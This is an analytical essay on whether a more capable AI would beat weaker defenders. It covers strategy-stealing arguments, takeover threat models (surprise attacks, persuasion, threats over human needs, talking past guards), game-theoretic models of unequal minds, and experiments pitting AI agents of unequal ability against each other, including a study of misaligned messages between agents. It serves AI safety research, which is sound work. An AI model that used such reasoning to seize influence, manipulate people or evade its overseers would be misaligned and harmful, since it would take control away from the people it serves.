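Smallpox fits the argument better than guns. Nobody in Mexico understood how it worked, including the Spaniards who brought it, so people couldn't learn how to stop it by seeing its effects. The Spaniards didn't plan the epidemic, but an attacker who understood disease much better than its victims could cause one deliberately. The defenders might then lose most of their people before they learned enough to respond.

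### Copying as a substitute for invention

A side that can't invent a strategy may still be able to copy it. The idea of strategy-stealing comes from proofs in game theory. Suppose two players take turns in a game where both have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if going second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

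The mathematician John Nash used this argument to prove that the first player can always force a win in Hex, a board game that can't end in a draw. But the proof doesn't show which moves win, and a beginner who goes first will still lose to an expert. A side may have a strategy that guarantees a good result but be unable to work it out.

Jessica Taylor proved a related result about groups in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In the game, each player chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed total among themselves. The division may also depend on some fact that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor showed that if a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* above 1, and knows the other side's strategy, it can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total.

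Suppose, for example, that 99 of 100 players form a coalition. The outsider may use a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Each coalition member copies those probabilities and chooses independently. All 100 players are then using the same strategy in a symmetric game, so each can expect 1 percent and the coalition can expect 99 percent. The members don't have to know which action the outsider will pick. They also don't need to share secrets, which matters because a small group may find it easier to spy on a large group than the other way round.

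Taylor saw a major difficulty in applying this to the real world, where a player's best move depends on its position and resources. If an AI gets rich by spotting and buying an undervalued company, 99 others can't buy the same company. They would have to copy the AI's general way of turning its circumstances into resources, and Taylor thought it was not obvious how to work that out from its behaviour. If the AI thinks better, its general way of gaining resources may just be its intelligence, which the others lack.

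### Christiano's assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applied Taylor's result to the long-term future. Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. Christiano proposed that whatever the AI does to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. If so, people could expect to keep about 99 percent. He specified that their influence should be flexible, so that they could decide later how to use it, since people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

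The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. An aligned AI could make money exactly as an unaligned one does, but pay it into a different bank account. Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point, though not strictly true. He adds that a large majority can also stop the minority from doing something bad. To shut down an AI, people would have to find and control the computers it was running on, but they would not need to understand its plans.

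He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people might learn to build smart AIs without learning to align them. Building a very smart AI would then be a good strategy for anyone who shared whatever goals such AIs have, and nobody else could copy it. People would have no AI they could trust, so the gap between the two sides' minds would be as wide as possible. The case is milder if the defenders can copy the strategy by building an aligned AI, but theirs is weaker than the other side's.

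A better thinker can also gain an advantage through persuasion. If an aligned AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what that person wants. People could protect themselves by talking to one another only under strict controls, but most would find that a terrible way to live. Some values may also be easier to argue for than others, so somebody with a simple ideology could win converts in a way that somebody with subtle values could not copy. This could happen between equally clever people, though a more persuasive mind would make it worse.

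Christiano also worries that AIs could coordinate better than people. Their goals may be easier to state precisely, which would help them agree on a compromise and work together very efficiently. People might be unable to form 99 equally efficient groups. He doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because people already have reasonable ways to cooperate when they all want flexible influence.

Several of his other failures would remain even if both sides thought equally well. People need food and breathable air, so an AI that needs neither can threaten them in a way they can't return. An AI that doesn't care whether the world survives can take risks that people would refuse. People also spend most of their resources on living. If an AI with 1 percent of the world's resources devoted all of them to gaining influence, while people devoted only a tenth of theirs, the AI would account for about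 9 percent of the total effort.

### What people can't understand

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about alignment for many years, objected in the comments on Christiano's post that people may not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An aligned AI that deferred to its users would defer to them even when they misunderstood, so it would do worse than an AI that pursued their real interests with all its ability, especially if unaligned AIs were exploiting human errors.

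Christiano answered that people would not have to choose the strategy. Their instruction to the AI would be closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "start a car company", and the AI would work out which resources were worth having. In his plan, it would learn this from an even smarter AI that knew everything unaligned AIs knew about which resources are useful.

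Wei Dai then distinguished between understanding a plan and evaluating it. A person understands a plan when they themselves grasp why it should work. To evaluate it, they only need to take part in a procedure that reliably scores it, perhaps with help from other AIs. Mathematicians do something similar when a computer checks a proof too long for anyone to follow. Wei Dai guessed that Christiano was relying on evaluation, although Christiano said he didn't use the two terms this way.

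People's own limits matter much less if they can evaluate plans they don't understand. But a war plan can't be checked the way a proof can, because its success depends on what the enemy does. The AIs that score such a plan would have to think nearly as well as the opponent. Christiano's answer to Wei Dai therefore helps people whose aligned AI is about as capable as the unaligned one, and helps much less if their AI is less capable.

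Wei Dai also thought "assumption" was a misleading word for something that people would have to make true. He thought that if this proved too hard, they would do better to work on something else, such as getting governments to prevent unaligned AIs from arising. Christiano agreed that the goal needed a better name.

Failing to think of a strategy is different from being unable to use it, and the remedies differ as well.

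| Obstacle | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of the strategy | Atahualpa did not expect Pizarro's ambush | A warning from somebody who has seen it |
| People see the strategy but not why it works | A builder in the eleventh century with a blueprint of an air conditioner | An explanation, or a trusted test |
| People understand it but are not equipped for it | American officers in Vietnam whose troops had trained for a war in Europe | Time, money and retraining |
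| People could use it only by destroying what they care about | Threatening to release a plague | A different defence |

Only the first two are failures of thought, and copying solves the first only if the victim survives long enough to copy. If an AI found a better way to make money, others could study its success for years and imitate it, but they could not imitate a surprise attack that had already destroyed them. Strategy-stealing therefore protects much better against a slow accumulation of power than against a sudden seizure of it.

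### Is intelligence such a large advantage?

All of this matters less if better minds don't find much better strategies. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that intelligence beats other advantages as reliably as people assume. Grace notes that elephants don't rule gnats, despite being smarter. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and people could deny an AI all of these.

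We can't learn much about conflict from the figures on income. Most clever people are not trying to overpower anyone, and those who are have clever rivals. Chess is a closer comparison because the players directly oppose each other, and a much better player wins almost every game. Grace accepts that AIs have plenty of room to outdo people at competitive tasks, where a little more skill always helps.

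Grace's argument about weapons is harder to answer. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person should not be able to out-invent a whole society on its own, but it might not be alone. Grace thinks the outcome depends on the total amount of AI thinking. AIs that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs equal to a million human civilisations probably could. She also expects AIs to be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating.

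Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that earlier work answers Grace's objections or that they disappear if one changes the argument slightly. For instance, one could consider a much stronger AI built later instead of the first AI to surpass people. But by then people would also have stronger AIs to help them. Grace similarly says that we should compare an advanced AI with people who have the best available tools, not with people on their own.

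### Positions that no mind can win

Erik Hoel, the neuroscientist who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, argues that some positions are hopeless for any mind. He thinks even an unpractised chess player could beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, he guesses that great human players would consistently beat a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late. He compares a new superintelligence facing humanity to a StarCraft player with a single worker on a map covered with enemy bases.

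Hoel is surely right that such positions exist, but it is unclear whether a new AI would be in one. Chess and StarCraft have fixed rules, and a StarCraft worker can't persuade its opponents to let it run their bases. One of Hoel's readers thought the more likely danger was that people would give an AI control willingly, because they would be tempted to hand over more and more decisions until they could not manage without it.

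Hoel also asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. Weather is chaotic, meaning small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only ten days. AI Impacts considers whether chaos could limit how far AIs can surpass people. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI would win by playing "3-dimensional chess", partly because prediction is difficult.

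But an AI might not need to predict a system to control it. Another of Hoel's readers replied that you don't have to forecast the weather if your plan works in any weather. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI gave the example of the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor, which is so chaotic that it would escape within milliseconds if fast, fairly simple control systems didn't constantly correct it.

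Chaos may therefore be a better defence against long, complicated plans than against a fast opponent that can adjust as it goes. But frequent correction requires access. The reactor's controllers have it because they are wired to the magnets, whereas an AI in hiding would risk being discovered every time it intervened.

### Physics and slow experiments

The laws of physics also limit all minds, but human brains are nowhere near those limits. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours, never sleep and can copy themselves. They add that a mind far ahead in just one or two respects might have a decisive advantage.

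A more serious obstacle is that an AI would probably need experiments to develop a new weapon. One participant in a discussion at Understanding AI gave the example of a rocket, which even a million very fast AIs could not design without physical tests. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* is about how much a fast mind could infer from very little data. On the EA Forum, a critic of the animated version complained that its characters work out far too much, since nobody could learn how five-dimensional aliens reproduce from a video of them touching a rock.

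Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times faster would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop would remain, so the whole trip would be only two and a half times faster.

They also argue that better thinking can shorten the time spent on testing. A good scientist can find the answer in old data, devise a quicker test or run many tests at once. Sometimes a scientist can skip the test by building something that works whichever theory is right. For example, they report that engineers programmed early GPS satellites with two clocks, one that followed Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not.

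Their best practical example is the Human Genome Project. Researchers expected it to take 15 years and finished two years early, after mapping most of the genome in the last two years with better methods. This shows that clever people can speed up slow research, but the project still took 13 years. A much better mind might have invented the faster methods at the beginning, but it would still have had to build and test the new machines.

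### How many such strategies are there?

Most of the disagreement is about how many strategies exist that are strong enough to decide the contest, unknown to the weaker side, and usable quickly. Nobody has been able to test this. Yudkowsky and Soares think there are a great many such strategies, while Hoel thinks most problems have no dramatic shortcut, however clever one is.

A strategy has to meet all three conditions to be dangerous in this way. An attacker in the eleventh century could not have used the air conditioner, because even a modern engineer with the blueprint would have had no electricity and nobody to make the parts. But the first smallpox vaccine, from 1796, required only an infected cow and something sharp, so people could have used it centuries earlier if they had known about it. Both kinds of discovery are common in history, and nobody knows how many of the second kind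 remain to be made.

The number of routes matters because, as Quirk points out, an AI needs only one of them to work. Suppose a defender had a 95 percent chance of blocking each route, independently of the others. Its chance of blocking every route would be about 90 percent if there were two, but only 36 percent if there were 20. The defender's real odds could be better, because a failed attempt would alert it and one precaution might block several routes at once. They could also be worse, because it would probably have much less than a 95 percent chance of stopping an attack it had never imagined.

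The weaker side will struggle to estimate how many strategies it has missed, because it can't list them. If a security team searches for ways to destroy a country and finds none, that offers some reassurance about attackers no cleverer than the team, but less about a superintelligence. A defender AI only a few months behind its opponent could make a better list than people could, but it might still miss strategies the opponent had found in those months. Kokotajlo also emphasises this danger.

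People have more control over how quickly an opponent could use a strategy. They can't list weapons nobody has imagined, but nearly all such weapons would need a laboratory, a factory, money or access to important computers. Guards and inspectors can make these resources harder to get without knowing what an intruder would do with them. Such controls would not stop an AI that could talk its way past the guards, or one that already ran the laboratory.

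## Game models of unequal resources and unequal minds

In real contests, the sides usually differ in both resources and thinking, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the result. Game theorists can vary one and hold the other fixed, but they must list every possible move in advance, so neither side can surprise the other with a move that isn't on the list. For these restricted contests, they can calculate exactly how much a better mind can take from a worse one.

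### The Colonel Blotto game

In the Colonel Blotto game, two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans. Whoever sends more forces to a field wins it, and each commander wants to win as many fields as possible. The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the game in 1921 and solved it for equal forces on three fields. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) reports that a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force, which dealt with unequal forces on two fields, remained the state of the art for more than fifty years.

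*The Colonel Blotto game* (Roberson, 2006) solves the game for unequal forces on three or more equally valuable fields. If both sides play as well as possible, the poorer side wins, on average, a share of the fields equal to half the ratio of its resources to the richer side's. It wins half the fields with equal resources and a quarter with half the resources.

The formula applies if the ratio of the poorer side's resources to the richer side's is greater than 2 divided by the number of fields, a condition that Roberson (2010) corrected slightly in *Errata*. Below that threshold, the poorer side does worse than the formula suggests. With ten fields, it wins nothing if the richer side has at least ten times its resources, because the richer side can then match the poorer side's entire force on every field.

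### An example with ten fields

Suppose there are ten fields, and one side has 1 unit of force and the other has 4. The ratio is 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so the poorer side expects to win 12.5 percent of the fields, or 1.25 of them.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, describe the mixed, or randomized, strategies that produce this result. The richer side sends every field a random force between 0 and 0.8, averaging 0.4. The poorer side leaves each field empty three-quarters of the time and otherwise draws from the same range as its opponent. It therefore contests a quarter of the fields and wins half of those, or one in eight overall. Kovenock and Roberson call this a "guerrilla warfare" strategy.

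A cleverer opponent can't raise its average above 8.75 fields, even if it knows the poorer side's probabilities. On average, it wins 7.5 fields that the poorer side leaves empty, and its 4 units win it another 1.25. Moving force between fields doesn't help, because each unit adds the same amount to its expected total on every field, up to 0.8 units per field.

The result changes if one side can foresee the other's actual allocation. The table's figures for those cases are simple calculations, not published results.

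| What the sides foresee | Fields won by the side with 1 | Fields won by the side with 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The richer side foresees the poorer side's allocation | 0 | 10 |
| Neither side foresees the other's allocation | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| The poorer side foresees an even split | 2 | 8 |
| The poorer side foresees a random split | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 |

If the richer side knows how the poorer side has divided its 1 unit, it can win every field by sending slightly more to each, using just over 1 unit in total. If the richer side instead puts 0.4 on each field and the poorer side knows this, the poorer side can win two fields with a little over 0.8. It can't win a third, because that would require more than 1.2 in total.

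A random split is more vulnerable to an opponent who can see it, because it leaves some fields lightly defended. If the ten random forces are roughly independent, then on average the weakest is about 0.07 units, the four weakest total about 0.73, and the five weakest total about 1.09. An opponent with 1 unit can therefore usually win four fields and often a fifth.

The richer side can therefore protect itself against any amount of foresight by splitting its force evenly, which guarantees it eight fields. Splitting at random is expected to win only 0.75 more fields if the opponent can't see the split, and isn't worth doing if the opponent can.

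The same arithmetic shows that, in this game, doubling a side's resources more than makes up for its being completely predictable. If both sides have 1 unit, the predictable side's opponent can concede the most heavily defended field and win the other nine. With 2 units against 1, the predictable side could put 0.2 on each field and keep six, because its opponent would need more than 1 unit to win five.

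This is encouraging for people facing a new misaligned AI that has few resources. But a defender AI that both has fewer resources than its opponent and is easier to predict would win nothing.

### Knowing what the fields are worth

A side can also know more than its opponent about the battlefields. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) models a poorer side that knows what each battlefield is worth and a richer side that knows only the probabilities of the possible values.

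The information always helped the poorer side. With two fields, it was never enough to win more than half the total value, but with three it sometimes was. In the three-field version, one field was valuable and the other two were minor, and only the poorer side knew which was which, so it could concentrate its forces on the valuable one. By the paper's formula, a side with half its opponent's resources wins more than half the total value if each minor field is worth less than about 18 percent of the valuable one. A side with a third of the resources or less never does.

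The three-field result comes from a variant called General Lotto, in which each side has to stay within its budget only on average. This simplifies the mathematics and usually approximates Blotto well with ten or more fields, but it is less reliable with three. The exact cut-offs therefore matter less than the general pattern that knowledge can make up for a moderate shortage of resources but not a severe one.

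Paarporn and colleagues also considered a poorer side that had to give up part of its budget to get the information. When this took a fifth of the budget, the information was sometimes not worth getting. A defender that puts a lot of its resources into studying its opponent could face the same problem, since it would have less left for defence.

### How a coin protects a weaker mind

The simplest example of protection by randomness is the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If you choose your side by a fair coin toss, you will win half the time on average, whether your opponent is a child or a superintelligence. Every pattern of play does equally well against you, because your opponent can't use anything they have learned about you to predict the toss.

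Choosing moves by coin flip takes away the better mind's advantage in prediction, but it also stops the player who does it from winning more than half the time against a bad player. A weaker mind should usually accept that trade, because trying to outguess a better opponent gives that opponent something to predict.

To protect itself by randomising, a defender needs to know how much damage each attack would do. Suppose a convoy can take a mountain road or a valley road, and an ambush would destroy three trucks in the mountains but only one in the valley. The convoy should take the mountain road a quarter of the time, because it then loses an average of 0.75 trucks wherever the enemy waits. If it wrongly expected equal damage on both roads and chose by a fair coin toss, an enemy who always waited in the mountains would destroy an average of 1.5 trucks, twice as many.

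The right probabilities can also be very hard to find. In one version of Blotto, commanders must assign whole troops, and mathematicians are still working out the best strategies for some unequal forces. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) solved many of these cases but left others open, such as 40 troops against 5 on ten fields. Computers can solve particular cases without a general formula, although the first theoretically fast method needed too much computation to be practical.

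But somebody only has to find the strategy once. A good mixed strategy still works after the enemy has read about it, unlike a surprise attack, so a weaker mind can take one from a textbook. The weaker mind must still hide the result of each random draw. An opponent that broke into the computer generating the random numbers would have the same advantage as the commander who sees the other side's allocation.

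### Machines with limited memory

When matching pennies is played repeatedly, one player may be able to remember more than the other. Game theorists often represent such players as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. For example, a machine with two states could play heads until its opponent first plays tails, and then play tails forever. A machine with more states can follow more complicated strategies.

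In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) asked how much larger one machine must be than the other to gain from the other's limitations. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side chooses a machine below its size limit, possibly at random, and the two machines then play forever.

If the smaller machine has *n* states, the larger one gains almost nothing when *n* is large, unless its size grows exponentially with *n*. More precisely, its advantage disappears as *n* grows if the natural logarithm of its size, divided by *n*, goes to zero, as it does for a machine with *n*² or even *n*¹⁰ states.

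The proof shows how the smaller side can defend itself. That side draws a list of *n* random moves and builds a machine that repeats the list whatever the opponent does. To exploit the list, the other machine would have to identify it from the moves played. In matching pennies there are 2ⁿ possible lists, so a machine with far fewer states than that can't keep track of which one it is facing.

A large enough machine can overcome this defence. Ben-Porath described one that first identifies its opponent and then plays the best reply. The smaller machine can then get no more than it would by announcing its moves in advance, so in matching pennies it loses nearly every round.

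Neyman and Spencer's *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (2008) locates the threshold more exactly. In matching pennies, the larger machine can predict nearly all of its opponent's moves once it has about 2ⁿ states. A machine slightly below the threshold already wins most of the time, so there is no sudden jump at that point.

An exponential lead in states is easy to get with ordinary computer memory, because each extra bit doubles the number of states. A memory of 20 bits has about a million. To defeat a repeating list of a million coin tosses, a machine needs about 2 to the power of a million states, which takes only a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and any modern phone has that much memory. Ben-Porath's theorem therefore does not show that a defender AI is safe unless its opponent has exponentially more computers.

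In the theorem, the owners can use chance only when choosing their machines. A real defender can do better by tossing a new coin every round. The opponent then has no list to learn, so no amount of memory helps it.

The length of the contest also matters, because the larger machine cannot use what it has recorded until the list starts to repeat. Neyman and Spencer point out that nobody had fully worked out how long the better player needs. Against a machine with *n* states, a player with unlimited memory has enough time if the number of rounds is much larger than *n* log *n*. The conjecture is that this player gains nothing if the number of rounds is much smaller.

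These results deal with only one kind of cognitive inferiority. Ben-Porath separates the complexity of a strategy from the difficulty of choosing it, and he limits only the complexity. His players may be brilliant at choosing a strategy, but a simple machine has to carry it out. A less capable defender AI might have plenty of memory and still choose a bad strategy, and the theorem does not cover that case.

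### The tyranny of the weak

When the two sides have some interests in common, a limited player can benefit from its limitations. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) studied repeated games between a finite automaton and a player with no limits on its reasoning. They found that the weaker player could sometimes "blackmail" the stronger one.

Suppose two players divide ten coins every day. Each names a number, and both get what they asked for if the numbers add up to ten or less. Otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a machine that always asks for nine. Its clever opponent can get one coin a day by asking for one, or nothing by asking for more. If the machine could learn, the opponent might refuse to cooperate for a week to teach it to ask for less. Since it can't, the opponent's best choice is to ask for one coin and let the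 machine have nine.

In Gilboa and Samet's model, the clever player has a strategy that does at least as well as any other, whichever machine the weaker player chooses. The clever player can experiment until it understands the machine, then play the best response to it. This works because the model includes only machines that can get from any of their states to any other, so none can punish a single early experiment forever. But the weaker player can predict that the clever player will do this, and can choose a machine for which the clever player's best response suits the weaker player.

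A defender AI might deter attacks in the same way. If a misaligned AI needed working factories, people could build a system that would destroy them in an attack and that nobody could persuade not to. The attacker would then have a reason to bargain, even if it was much cleverer than the defender. This would work only if the attacker knew about the system beforehand and couldn't disable it. A misaligned AI could also make threats of this kind, and might be better at making them believable.

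Stubbornness helps the weaker side only if the stronger side has something to lose from a fight. Gilboa and Samet found that in a zero-sum game, the unlimited player can eventually force any finite automaton down to the payoff the automaton could have guaranteed by itself. Stubbornness gives a weak mind no extra bargaining power against an opponent that wants complete control and loses little by fighting for it.

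### When one loss is enough

In Blotto, each side's score is the number of fields it wins, so a side can lose one field out of ten and still win. Many defenders are in a worse position, because an attacker needs only one way in.

Paarporn and Marden solve the game for a defender who must hold every field, using the General Lotto rules, which require each side to stay within its budget only on average. The attacker should put everything on one field chosen at random, and the defender should put the same random amount on every field. With ten fields, a defender with 1 unit has a 1.25 percent chance of holding them all against an attacker with 4. If neither side could ever exceed its budget, the defender would have no chance, because the attacker could always win by putting more than 1 unit on a single field.

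The richer side also does worse when it must hold every field. A defender with 4 units against an attacker with 1 has only a 20 percent chance of holding all ten fields, although in ordinary Blotto it would expect to win 8.75 of them. It would need ten times the attacker's resources to have an even chance. Splitting its units evenly no longer protects it, because the attacker can put its 1 unit on a single field and beat the 0.4 there.

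The right version for a contest with a misaligned AI depends on which losses people could survive. They could survive losing some money, some data centres or even a war in one region, and ordinary Blotto is the better model for contests over such things. But a single engineered plague might kill nearly everyone. A large advantage in resources would protect people much less against attacks of that kind, even if their defender AI thought as well as its opponent.

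### Adding battlefields

Some models let players change the game in a limited way. In *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010), each side can add battlefields before the fighting starts. The poorer side adds some if the gap in resources is large enough, while the richer side never does. More battlefields spread the richer side's forces more thinly and give the poorer side more chances to find a weak spot.

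Roberson's formulas show how much adding battlefields can help the weaker side. A side with 1 unit of resources against an opponent's 10 wins none of ten battlefields, because the opponent can put 1 unit on each. With twenty battlefields, it wins 5 percent of them on average.

In that model, both sides know about the new fields before they divide their forces, but a better mind might find fields that its opponent doesn't know exist. Suppose a side with 4 units defends ten fields against a side with 1 unit that has found five more. The smaller side wins those five with almost no troops and still expects to win 1.25 of the other ten. Its expected share is about 42 percent of all fifteen fields, instead of 12.5 percent. The larger side's extra troops and random deployment don't protect the five fields it doesn't know about.

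## Experiments with AI players of unequal ability

Unlike the commanders in a Blotto game, AI players can try moves that nobody listed in advance. Researchers can also give two AI models the same money or cards, so that the models differ only in ability. The more capable model usually does better in these experiments. In the board game Go, however, a program that loses to amateurs learned to beat one that is far better than any human.

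### A market run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment from December 2025 in which 69 of the AI company's employees let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the office chat program without consulting anyone.

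The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one run was real, and it was one of the all-Opus runs. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. They didn't learn which run was real, or how the runs differed, until they had answered a survey.

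Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could compare the same person's results with each. People closed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on the results.

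The AI players in the mixed runs had equal budgets but unequal ability, the reverse of an asymmetric war. The weaker players did worse, as the reversal argument predicts, although their losses were modest.

### Losing without noticing

The employees also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

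North Vietnam's leaders changed their methods because they could see that they were losing pitched battles. A side that doesn't know it is losing has no reason to change its methods or look for help. People who relied on a weaker AI could lose money and influence for years through deals that all looked fair.

The survey is weaker evidence than the prices. A difference of two or three dollars is easy to miss when people also care about which items they get, and 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference for Opus. The participants also had no particular reason to suspect a disadvantage, whereas anyone relying on a defender AI would presumably watch for one. But they might have little evidence to judge by. Anthropic could measure the gap because it had sold the same goods in four parallel markets, a comparison that people can't make in real life, where there is only one market.

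The market was also friendly. The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, some had asked their agents to be nice, and no agent was trying to ruin another. Both models are now old. The experiment shows that a gap in ability can leave the weaker side worse off even when nobody is hostile, but it doesn't show how much a hostile AI could take.

### When position matters more than ability

Simulated bargaining gives a similar result, with some important exceptions. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2 percent more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's.

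In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. If they failed to agree within ten rounds, both got nothing.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini, played each other as both buyer and seller. As the buyer, GPT-5.2 got 52.3 percent of the joint profit, while GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent. As the seller, GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 and GPT-5-mini $680. The stronger model did better partly by holding out longer.

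Patience affected the split of the profit more than ability did. Both agents' instructions included how quickly a deal would lose value for each of them. With each extra round, a patient agent's profit kept 90 percent of its value and a very impatient agent's kept only 40 percent. In the negotiations between these two models, the buyer got about 67 percent of the profit when it was patient and the seller very impatient, and about 26 percent when this was reversed. Reversing the patience therefore moved the split by about 40 percentage points, compared with 17 for reversing the models.

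This supports the view that a good position can make up for a moderate gap in ability. It also resembles Mack's explanation of small wars, in which the side that can wait has the advantage. But both agents here needed an agreement, and the weaker one could always refuse a bad offer. A misaligned AI that could take what it wanted would not need to bargain.

Being able to refuse helps a weaker agent only if it recognises a bad offer. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, the least capable group accepted a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, despite instructions not to, while the most capable group never did. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking each contract's expected profit, which would protect a weak negotiator without making it more capable.

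Ability did not reliably predict the winner when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3 percent of the profit when it sold to the other companies' best models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did well as both seller and buyer, and often opened by demanding more than 80 percent of the profit. These differences may reflect bargaining habits learned in training more than reasoning ability.

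All nine models also split the profit more evenly than theory predicts. When copies of the same model negotiated and the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the buyer should have got about 13 percent of the profit, but it got 40 percent. An AI without this tendency might get much more out of a weaker opponent.

### Contests with a winner and a loser

Card games are closer to conflict, because one player's gain is the other's loss. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 new computer-generated betting games, so that no model could have learned them in training. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches. Each pair played every deal twice, swapping seats in between, so neither could benefit from better cards.

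The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, would on average finish a game about 3.3 chips ahead of the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B. In the eight most complex games, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.6 chips. Part of the increase came from higher stakes, but the gap still grew by about a third after adjusting for them. The gap was widest in games where the best move depended on what would happen later in the deal. If this pattern holds outside card games, a weaker mind should do relatively better in short, simple contests than in long, complicated ones.

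Llama was far behind every other model, and only about 1.3 chips separated GPT-6 Astra from the second-weakest model. The differences among the top models were too small to measure reliably. GPT-6 Astra, which joined the tournament in September 2026, rated 0.08 chips above GPT-5.4, which had played in the spring.

One reason is that the best models had little left to improve. The researchers calculated perfect play for 27 of the games and used it as an opponent. Five leading models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. A cleverer player can gain little against one that is already close to perfect. This helps a slightly weaker AI in any contest simple enough to master, though war and politics are probably not that simple.

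Most of the models didn't randomise as perfect play requires, but this weakness need not last. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), access to a randomiser cut a prepared opponent's extra winnings against GPT-6 Luna from 23.6 percent to 3.7 percent.

Shadarevian and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know an opponent's strategy. They had models play against programs with fixed strategies, sometimes giving the models a full description of the program's moves. The description improved the models' results by 0.72 chips per game, about the difference in rating between GPT-6 Astra and Gemma 4 31B, a mid-ranking model. Knowing exactly how an opponent will play can therefore help as much as a large lead in general ability, at least when the opponent never changes.

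Contests with more than two players are less predictable than contests between two. *FM-Bench* (2026) put 15 AI agents in charge of rival teams in one simulated league for 20 seasons. Ten models won the title, and the defending champion won only twice. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall record but won just four titles. A player that is clearly better than each rival separately might not dominate when it faces them all at once.

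Stronger models don't necessarily target weaker ones. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had twelve models run competing vending businesses and email one another. The more capable models were no more likely than less capable ones to send misaligned messages, and they did not direct them especially at weaker rivals. This is evidence of how these models tend to behave, but it doesn't show what they could do if they tried to exploit a weaker opponent.

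A model can also earn less because it cooperates when others don't. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), five agents played a game about splitting a restaurant bill in which they announced their intentions beforehand. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points per round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. *When Agents Lie* attributes this gap to differences in how the models treated the announcements, since an agent that complied with them lost part of its payoff to those that did not. A Claude agent in the same position did as well as the GPT agents.

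### A weak player that beat a superhuman one

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. These programs learned only from games against KataGo, which had itself learned by self-play.

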